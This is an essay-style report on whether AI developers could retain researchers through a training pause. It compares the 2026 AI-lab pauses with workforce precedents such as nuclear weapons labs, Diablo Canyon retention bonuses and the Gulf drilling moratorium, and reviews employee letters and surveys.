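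The earlier assumption that a pause would cut a company's share price by 40% remains untested. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An employee due to receive 10,000 shares gained about $146,000. The article gives no cause for the rise, and the shares had moved a lot for other reasons. Anthropic was also still selling all its current models, and six weeks gives customers little time to switch. If it fell a year behind, customers would be able to buy better models elsewhere, and the share price could react very differently.

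The pauses are better evidence about the first weeks of a long pause. They show that managers can halt specific kinds of training, find useful work for at least some of the people affected, and restart without the organisation collapsing. The April transfers extend this evidence to two or three months, which would cover the riskiest part of a pause by one company alone.

The evidence does not extend to longer pauses. People can put up with a dull assignment for six weeks because they know it will end, and many of those who moved in 2026 could see capabilities research continuing around them and expect to rejoin it. In a full pause of a year, they would have no such research to rejoin until the end, and hundreds of people would need projects at once. Repeated short pauses might also wear people down, even if a single one does not. By January, some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning staff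 will have been through a month-long freeze, a summer pause and a round of transfers within ten months.

Anthropic's indefinite transfer of dozens of people to safety work is the closest thing so far to a trial of a long redeployment. The group is small, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its members volunteered. If Anthropic published how many were still on safety work in late 2027, how many had returned to capabilities research and how many had joined a competitor, other developers would have better evidence to plan with than a two-week pause provides.

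## How other fields kept specialists when their work stopped

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but some employers have had to keep specialists for years after their main work stopped. American nuclear weapons laboratories ended their test explosions in 1992 and still employed weapons designers decades later. A California utility spent several years persuading staff to stay at a nuclear power plant it planned to close. The comparison is limited because these people couldn't take their knowledge to a competitor as easily as an AI researcher can.

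### Weapons designers without tests

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. It had also stopped producing new weapons, so physicists who had designed and tested bombs turned to keeping the existing ones safe and reliable. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, they study ageing weapons with computer models and with experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. In the late 1990s, the government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program for ten years.

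Congress created the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), often called the Chiles Commission, to work out how to recruit and keep the people the weapons programme needed. Its members met more than 1,000 staff in groups and at least 100 in private. They sent a questionnaire to 10,700 workers, and 5,733 replied.

The commission concluded that the programme was not in crisis, but it had been losing people much faster than it replaced them. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left those divisions. About 250 of those who left seem to have left the laboratory, and the rest presumably moved to other work there. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes weapon components, hired 60 people into the programme and lost more than 1,200.

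The nuclear weapons laboratories lost staff mainly because managers cut hiring and offered incentives to retire early after the end of the Cold War reduced the workload. Outside recruiters were a smaller cause. By the late 1990s, more than 60% of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore were between 50 and 65. A new designer needed at least five years alongside experienced colleagues to become fully capable, so the laboratories had limited time to train successors. Most AI researchers are far from retirement, but a company that froze hiring during a long pause could also run short of people to train successors if its veterans resigned.

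The halt also removed nuclear tests, which had been the best way to judge whether a young designer had learned the job. Without tests, the laboratories had to rely on checking each other's calculations, and the commission found that they had yet to establish measures of success for their new training courses. Large training runs probably play a similar role in AI, because they show researchers whether their predictions were right. Someone hired in the second year of a full pause could learn all the company's methods and still have no proof of good judgement about a large run. Small permitted experiments would help, but they can't reveal problems that appear only in large runs.

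The laboratories were also supposed to be ready to resume testing, so they are a useful precedent for a company that hopes to restart development. The Chiles Commission found no plan for recalling trained people who had moved to other work, even those still at the same site. It proposed a small reserve of former weapons workers, citing the military, which pays reservists for periodic training and for being available when needed. An AI company could do this with researchers who had moved to universities or other teams, but it probably wouldn't want to brief those who had joined a rival.

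Officials were warned early about lost expertise but responded slowly. The Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise* dates a safety board's formal recommendation to December 1993, little more than a year after the last test. The department's implementation plan is dated February 1996, and the board did not close the matter until April 1999. Two years later, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still reported deep morale and personnel problems. Scheber and Harvey later assessed whether the country could design and produce new warheads, and described its readiness as repeatedly deficient over two decades.

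In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the weapons complex no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning it delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year. The knowledge was lost because production stopped, not because testing ended, but an AI company could lose unwritten methods in the same way. It would be sensible for researchers to write down what they know in the first weeks of a pause, while they are still there and have time. Thieves would want these documents, so security work would need to come first.

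In the commission's survey, job security was consistently among the three most important features of a job, along with challenging work and benefits. Many staff doubted the government's long-term commitment to the programme, and the commission thought these doubts made the programme look like a "sunset industry". The survey covered only people who had stayed, so it can't show why others left. Still, it suggests that redeployed AI researchers will want evidence that their new work has a future, which a bonus doesn't provide.

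The laboratories had a large advantage over an AI company because no other American employer wanted people to design nuclear weapons, and taking the work to another country would have been a serious crime. Other employers did want the staff's general skills, and government rules limited what the laboratories could pay. Unemployment among people with degrees in computer science, mathematics and several kinds of engineering was between 0.9% and 1.4%. But a weapons physicist who took a software job did not bring another country closer to a bomb, while a researcher who leaves a paused AI company may want to do the same work for someone else.

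### Grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would take their skills to other countries. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, salaries for Russian scientists plummeted and research money dried up, giving people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons both a motive and an opportunity to sell their knowledge. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea.

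The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which began paying weapons scientists for civilian research in 1994. The scientists could do this work without leaving their institutes, and many did it part-time alongside their old jobs. The grants paid for useful work and gave the scientists a reason to stay in Russia, but didn't necessarily end their weapons research.

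In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed just over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes to find out whether such programmes made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

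That is encouraging for redeployment, but the survey has serious gaps. Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, so the people who knew most about building nuclear weapons are largely missing. The US State Department's programme for the centre funded the survey to evaluate its own support for Russian science. Scientists who win grants may also have better prospects at home than those who don't, and this alone could make them less interested in leaving. Respondents who considered a job abroad would not necessarily have taken one, though others may have hidden their interest.

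At the end of 2007, GAO reviewed 97 projects in a similar programme run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half of the scientists the programme paid had never claimed any weapons experience. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists. A company that pays for safety projects during a pause could likewise spend most of the money on people no rival was trying to hire, and it might also train newcomers in skills a rival would want.

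Modest grants could matter in Russia because local pay had collapsed, but many AI researchers are already rich and a rival may offer them millions more. Joining a competitor is also an ordinary career move in AI, while a Russian scientist who went to North Korea risked prosecution and would have had to live there. If a fifth of scientists would consider such a move, the share of AI researchers who would consider a better-paid job in the same city is surely much higher.

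The centre eventually left Russia, and WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* observes that nobody in Moscow seemed to care. It attributes this partly to the scientists' loss of political influence and partly to the relative commercial success of Russia's nuclear industry. Foreign grants had been most valuable when scientists had little other support.

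### Bonuses at a nuclear plant due to close

In June 2016 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it would close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, when its two operating licences expired in 2024 and 2025. It needed about 1,500 employees to keep the plant running safely until then. The local newspaper New Times reported that 60% of the workforce would be eligible for full or partial retirement before 2024, so many could leave before the plant closed.

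PG&E and the unions agreed on a bonus of 25% of base salary for each year an employee stayed. Staff first committed to four years, ending in August 2020, and could then sign up for another three. The company said it based the 25% on average wages in the industry and on what would beat other employers' offers. A company lawyer told the state regulator that PG&E could manage losing 14% of its skilled workers, but a larger loss would be a serious challenge.

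PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023) reports that more than 90% of eligible staff fulfilled the four-year retention agreement and nearly 97% took part in the next agreement. These rates are high, but PG&E reported them while asking for permission to charge its customers for more bonuses. There was also no comparable plant without a bonus, and many employees might have stayed anyway for their pensions, their homes or a job they liked, especially since working at another nuclear plant would have meant leaving California.

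The regulator had made a similar objection. In January 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission found that PG&E had not shown it needed to pay so much, and allowed only enough for 15% bonuses. It approved $211.3 million for retention instead of the $352.1 million PG&E wanted, along with $11.3 million to retrain workers. It added that the company "should not be making promises to its employees" that it might be unable to keep. State lawmakers then overruled the regulator with *Public Utilities Code section 712.7*, which requires full funding for the programme, so nobody learned whether 15% would have been enough.

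PG&E made no retention payments in 2017 because the regulator had not yet approved them, then paid two years' worth, $104.6 million, in 2018. Most employees stayed through the delay and the threatened cut. An AI company can usually promise bonuses without a regulator's approval, but its investors might object, and its researchers could find new jobs faster than a reactor operator in a small coastal county could.

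The closing date then changed. California had power cuts during a heatwave in 2020, and electricity demand in the state broke a record in September 2022. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom approved a law letting the plant run for up to five more years (Turner, 2023, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Operations Assessment Report*). The second reactor began its extended operation in August 2025, one day after it had been due to shut down (PG&E, 2025, *Diablo Canyon Enters Full Extended Operations*).

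PG&E still wanted to pay bonuses after the reprieve, partly because 23% of the staff could already retire and that share would reach 34% by 2028. It asked for another $407.1 million for bonuses, still set at 25% of base pay, and split the time to late 2030 into four commitments of 16, 12, 36 and 22 months. It wanted shorter commitments partly to persuade people who could retire at any time to stay a little longer and train their successors. The regulator approved a settlement that cut the budget by $17 million (Atamturk, 2025, *Decision Denying Intervenor Compensation Claim of Community Legal Services*).

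PG&E proposed to pay for the two shorter commitments only once each had ended. During the two longer ones, it would pay every year, but anyone who left early would have to repay everything received since the commitment began. With average base pay of about $150,000, the bonus would be about $37,500 a year. Someone who resigned in the autumn of 2028, near the end of the 36-month commitment, would have to repay about $75,000 and would lose a third payment of $37,500. These terms give staff a strong reason to stay until the end, but California's new restrictions on repayment clauses would rule them out for an AI company, because the debt doesn't shrink with time served and the commitment lasts longer than two years.

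KCBX (2017) reported that Robert Budnitz, a member of the committee that reviews safety at the plant, doubted that every key employee would stay to the last day and then find a job the next. Because the plant was reprieved, the bonuses were never tested through a closure. The high completion rates come from years when closure was still some way off, so they are weaker evidence about the final months, when employees have most reason to accept another job in case there is none later.

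In early 2026, with another extension under discussion, a PG&E representative warned that prolonging the plant's life in small steps could make it harder to keep qualified employees, according to KCBX (2026). An AI company that extended a pause by three months at a time might have the same problem, since researchers couldn't plan for either a restart or a permanent change of job.

The biggest difference is that Diablo Canyon's operators kept running the same reactors throughout, and the bonus compensated them for having no long-term future there. During an AI pause, researchers may have good long-term prospects but lose the work they want to do now. Money may be a better substitute for job security than for interesting work, so the 90% is probably too optimistic a guide.

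### The end of the Space Shuttle

NASA also tried to keep its experts after it decided to retire the Space Shuttle by 2010, because it needed engineers and technicians to fly it safely until then. NASA's *Shuttle Human Capital Plan* (2006) described retaining critical skills as one of the programme's top risks. According to NASA's *Retention Bonuses*, the agency could pay bonuses of up to half of annual salary to keep people who met a critical need, including those who would otherwise have moved to another federal agency.

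In 2005, GAO reported that NASA and its main Shuttle contractor expected trouble keeping critically skilled staff if those staff saw no career path beyond the Shuttle. Later that year, GAO told Congress that it was also unclear whether there would be money for bonuses. Many Shuttle workers were expected to move to Constellation, the programme to build the next spacecraft, but the government sought to cancel it in 2010, before the last Shuttle had flown. A company that keeps researchers by promising them a role after the pause runs a similar risk, because it may not control whether that work goes ahead.

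It is hard to tell from the Shuttle program how much a bonus achieves without figures comparing workers who received one with those who didn't. *New Workforce Orbit*, an article on the transition, reports that NASA had one of the lowest attrition rates in government and was not allowed to lay off its own staff. Contractors' employees, who did much of the work, could be laid off.

### Six months without deepwater drilling

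The moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico was much closer in length to the pauses AI companies have discussed. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, the US government halted work on 33 deepwater rigs for a planned six months. A court blocked the first order, and the government issued a second. It lifted the ban on 12 October, about seven weeks early.

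In a report that September, federal agencies estimated that the Gulf coast had temporarily lost 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, fewer than in early forecasts. Rig operators had kept most of their crews and used the time to repair and upgrade equipment. Experienced crews take time to replace, so it made sense to pay them through a stop that seemed likely to end within months.

A few rigs left for other countries, which shows that a whole team can move at once if its employer finds work elsewhere. But the order resembled a joint pause in that it applied to every company drilling in deep water in the Gulf, so crews couldn't join a local rival that was still drilling. The order formally ended in October, but regulators didn't approve the first new well of the kind they had halted until the end of February 2011. A bonus that ended in October would have stopped four months too early, and a retention plan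 for an AI pause should allow for a similar delay before large training runs restart.

### Outside offers, end dates and similar work

The cases differ in so many ways that none can isolate the effect of a single condition.

| Staff | Were other employers bidding? | Was the end date known? | Did the substitute work use the same skills? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American weapons scientists | Yes, for their general skills | No | Mostly, but without tests | Los Alamos lost more than 400 from its weapons divisions and hired about 115 in four years |
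| Former Soviet weapons scientists | Western governments feared that hostile states would | No | Partly | About 20% would consider working for a hostile state, and fewer of those with Western grants |
| Diablo Canyon staff | Yes, mostly outside the region | Yes, until it changed | They kept their old jobs | More than 90% fulfilled a four-year agreement |
| Space Shuttle staff | Yes, for some skills | Roughly | They kept their old jobs until the end | NASA's own attrition was low, and the effect of bonuses is unknown |
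| Gulf rig crews | Yes, mainly abroad | Roughly | Mostly | Operators kept most of their crews |

In none of these cases could a large part of the staff move to a nearby competitor and do the same work for several times the pay. Diablo Canyon's bonus was enough to compete with ordinary offers from other employers. A 25% bonus on the $3 million a year in vesting shares from the earlier invented example would be $750,000. That is less than the $1.2 million the company would need just to make up for the fall in its share price, before countering any outside offer.

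A known end date probably helps, since the plant's staff and the rig crews, the two groups with the best retention figures, both had one. An AI company may not know when its pause will end, but it could still give staff fixed dates by offering a series of one-year commitments, each with its own payment, and telling them well before the end of each year whether it would offer another. PG&E's commitments similarly set out when each payment would come, and they could be honoured even if the plant's future changed.

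Giving specialists work similar to their old jobs seems to retain them better than it preserves their skills. Weapons physicists still did weapons physics after the US stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and many stayed for the rest of their careers, but some techniques went unused and almost disappeared. This would be harder to prevent in AI, because the easiest way to keep someone good at large training runs is to let them do one, which a pause would rule out. A company could instead have researchers practice the parts of a run that don't produce a more capable model, such as recovering from hardware failures or finding faults in a deliberately damaged small model.

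A joint pause with few developers outside it would look somewhat like the weapons laboratories, where other employers wanted people's general skills but almost none could use the dangerous ones. The main risk would be a slow loss of expertise over five or ten years. In a solo pause, competition for staff would begin on the first day. Diablo Canyon's completion rate is weak evidence that people would stay when a nearby company still offers their old job.

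## What AI researchers say about slowing down and staying

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and they promised nothing about their own jobs. A researcher could therefore sign the letter and, without contradicting it, later leave a company that paused alone.

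### Who signed, and what they added

A copy of the list saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

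In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by then. He adds that well-known people signed at a much higher rate.

Support for slowing down extends beyond the safety teams to some of the researchers who run the work that a pause would stop. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models do more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

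Many of the published comments are about slowing down together. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to avoid slowing while its competitors advance. Grace Atwood of Anthropic came closest to endorsing redeployment. She described slowing down as moving more of the industry's effort into safety research without reducing research overall. Only 70 signatories left a comment, so the rest may think differently.

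*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had talked to don't want a pause. Support for slowing down may have grown since. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. But people who take such worries to a reporter are probably more alarmed than their colleagues.

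Signing also carried very little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so most signatories were publicly agreeing with their employer. Staying at a paused company while a rival offers millions of dollars is much harder.

### Staff campaigns in the autumn of 2026

Researchers have had more success in changing their employers' policies from inside. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits staff with the reversal. Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. At Anthropic,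 researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Executives had other reasons to change course, including safety incidents and a political backlash. But Curi attributes much of the researchers' influence to how hard they are to replace. They could use that influence to demand a pause or to end one early. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Neither the investor nor Freedman, who expected a pause to help OpenAI keep researchers, offered figures.

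At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Whoever is right, a company that asks its staff this winter how they would react to a pause may get cautious answers.

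### The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Pachocki, resigned that night. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to the timeline *Five days*. *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (Catacora, 2023) puts the number at over 730, or roughly 95%. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

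The OpenAI staff's threat to leave was credible because they could have continued much of the same work at Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Microsoft also said it would match their pay. If they had left, the board would have been in charge of a company with almost no employees.

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive was also among the investors pressing the board to reinstate him. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave staff an extra month to opt in to the sale, according to a 2023 headline listed in a bibliography by the essayist Gwern.

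The OpenAI employees who signed the threat to move to Microsoft would have lost by carrying it out, because a mass departure would have made their shares nearly worthless. They stood to gain most if the board gave way. Once most of the staff had signed, refusing to sign did little to protect an employee's shares, which would lose their value if everyone else left. Unvested equity would give staff equally little reason to stay through a pause if they expected most of their colleagues to leave.

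Some OpenAI employees may have signed the letter because of social pressure. A commenter on *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared it to a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia were afraid not to sign. No published figures show how many signed for this reason rather than out of loyalty to Altman or worry about their shares.

The episode shows that research staff can organise a joint departure over a weekend, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause they support. The employees wanted to continue the same work under the same chief executive, and the board had given little explanation for removing him. If a trusted leader announced a pause and explained it, loyalty would give people a reason to stay. Pachocki, who left on the first night in 2023, now hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become normal until the industry has common safety standards, according to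 JRJ's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026). OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is not known to have led to a similar letter.

A pause that a board or a government forced on unwilling managers would look much more like OpenAI in 2023, because the managers might lead people out. A pause just before a large share sale or a stock listing might too. A rival would still have trouble absorbing a whole company, as Microsoft offered to do. Hiring the best 30 people would be easier and wouldn't require 95% of the staff to agree to leave.

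Altman's return prevented a mass departure but not individual ones. In *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, Hetzner (2023) reported that experts still thought a brain drain was possible. Fortune (2024) reported that several safety and policy staff left six months later, including Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger.

### Money, mission and Jacob Coxon

A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, though the two motives are hard to separate when an employer offers both. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers told Axios that even people with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed, so a retention bonus may matter to people who seem too wealthy to need one.

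Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, gave up money to leave Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 before moving to Anthropic in May 2026, and he resigned on 8 September with a post on X that was viewed more than 150 million times. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

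Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). If his grant vested evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it by staying two more months. That is about as strong a reason to wait as equity can provide. But he still had equity in OpenAI, which probably made the loss easier to bear, and after four months he had few ties to Anthropic.

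His resignation counts against the expectation that a pause would make capabilities researchers leave, since he worked on capabilities and left because there was no pause. He has said that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities may be necessary, according to Calcalist. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what competitive pressure would do later. A short pause by one company might not have removed that worry.

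Most people who share his fears have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this.

Not all resignations on principle concern the speed of development, either. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. A pause would do nothing about military contracts. The article argues that these people knew about the risks when they joined but later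 lost trust in the companies and their leaders. A pause might restore some of that trust if the company kept its promises about how long it would last and what it would do with the time.

### Whom a pause would keep and whom it would drive away

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* divides AI company staff into people who would rather be doing anything else yet fear what would happen without them, and people who love building powerful AI and expect it to save the world. A pause should make the first group more willing to stay and the second more likely to leave.

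The number of people who stay can then be misleading. Suppose that a pause persuades 30 researchers to stay who would have resigned over safety, and drives away 20 who want to keep building. The company has ten more researchers than it would have had without the pause. But suppose also that the 30 would have left the industry, as Coxon said he was doing, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and that the 20 all join a rival. The rival then gains 20 experienced people, and the pause has not kept anyone else from joining it.

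Some safety-minded researchers might also object to a pause by one company. Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that no rival would act as responsibly, so the company has to get there first. Someone who took the job for that reason could see a solo pause as giving the lead to people they trust less. They might still stay to do safety work, but the company would have to convince them that the pause made the outcome safer. A joint pause avoids this problem, which fits the comments on the July letter.

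### Surveys and what people actually do

Surveys of AI researchers cover risk and speed, but none appears to cover whether they would stay through a pause or move to safety work for a year. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a rate of about 17%. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI at 5%.

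The group's larger survey in late 2023 asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and the rest preferred the current speed. The survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. If the other 85% had all wanted slower progress, the true share would be about 90%, and if none of them had, it would be about 5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the result could depend heavily on who replied. Many respondents were academics, whom a company's pause would not affect.

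A smaller survey in 2023 asked directly about pausing, and *Coordinated Pausing* reports that 93% of respondents thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey went to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Its organisers chose whom to ask, and many of those people worked on safety or governance. Respondents who think a company should pause may also be unwilling to give up their own research when it does.

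Even answers to direct questions about leaving predict departures only moderately well. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined studies from many workplaces and found that intending to quit was one of the best predictors of quitting. The correlation was still a little under 0.4, which leaves most of the variation in who quits unexplained. AI researchers have been no more predictable. More than 730 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, and nearly all of them stayed. Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which contained nothing about leaving, and resigned six weeks later.

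The letter's signatories are also an unusual group. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, which has long recruited people who worry about AI risk, and thezvi noted the absence of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. The roughly 90% of Anthropic's employees who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, wanted something stronger, or avoided public statements. A company can't assume that all the signatories would stay during a pause or that all the non-signatories would leave.

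Before a pause begins, a developer could learn more by offering its capabilities researchers, say, 50 year-long places on safety teams, with the same pay and new equity grants, and seeing who applies. Volunteers would give up a year of their usual work, so applying would be stronger evidence of their views than signing a statement. The company would also learn which senior researchers their colleagues would follow into safety work.
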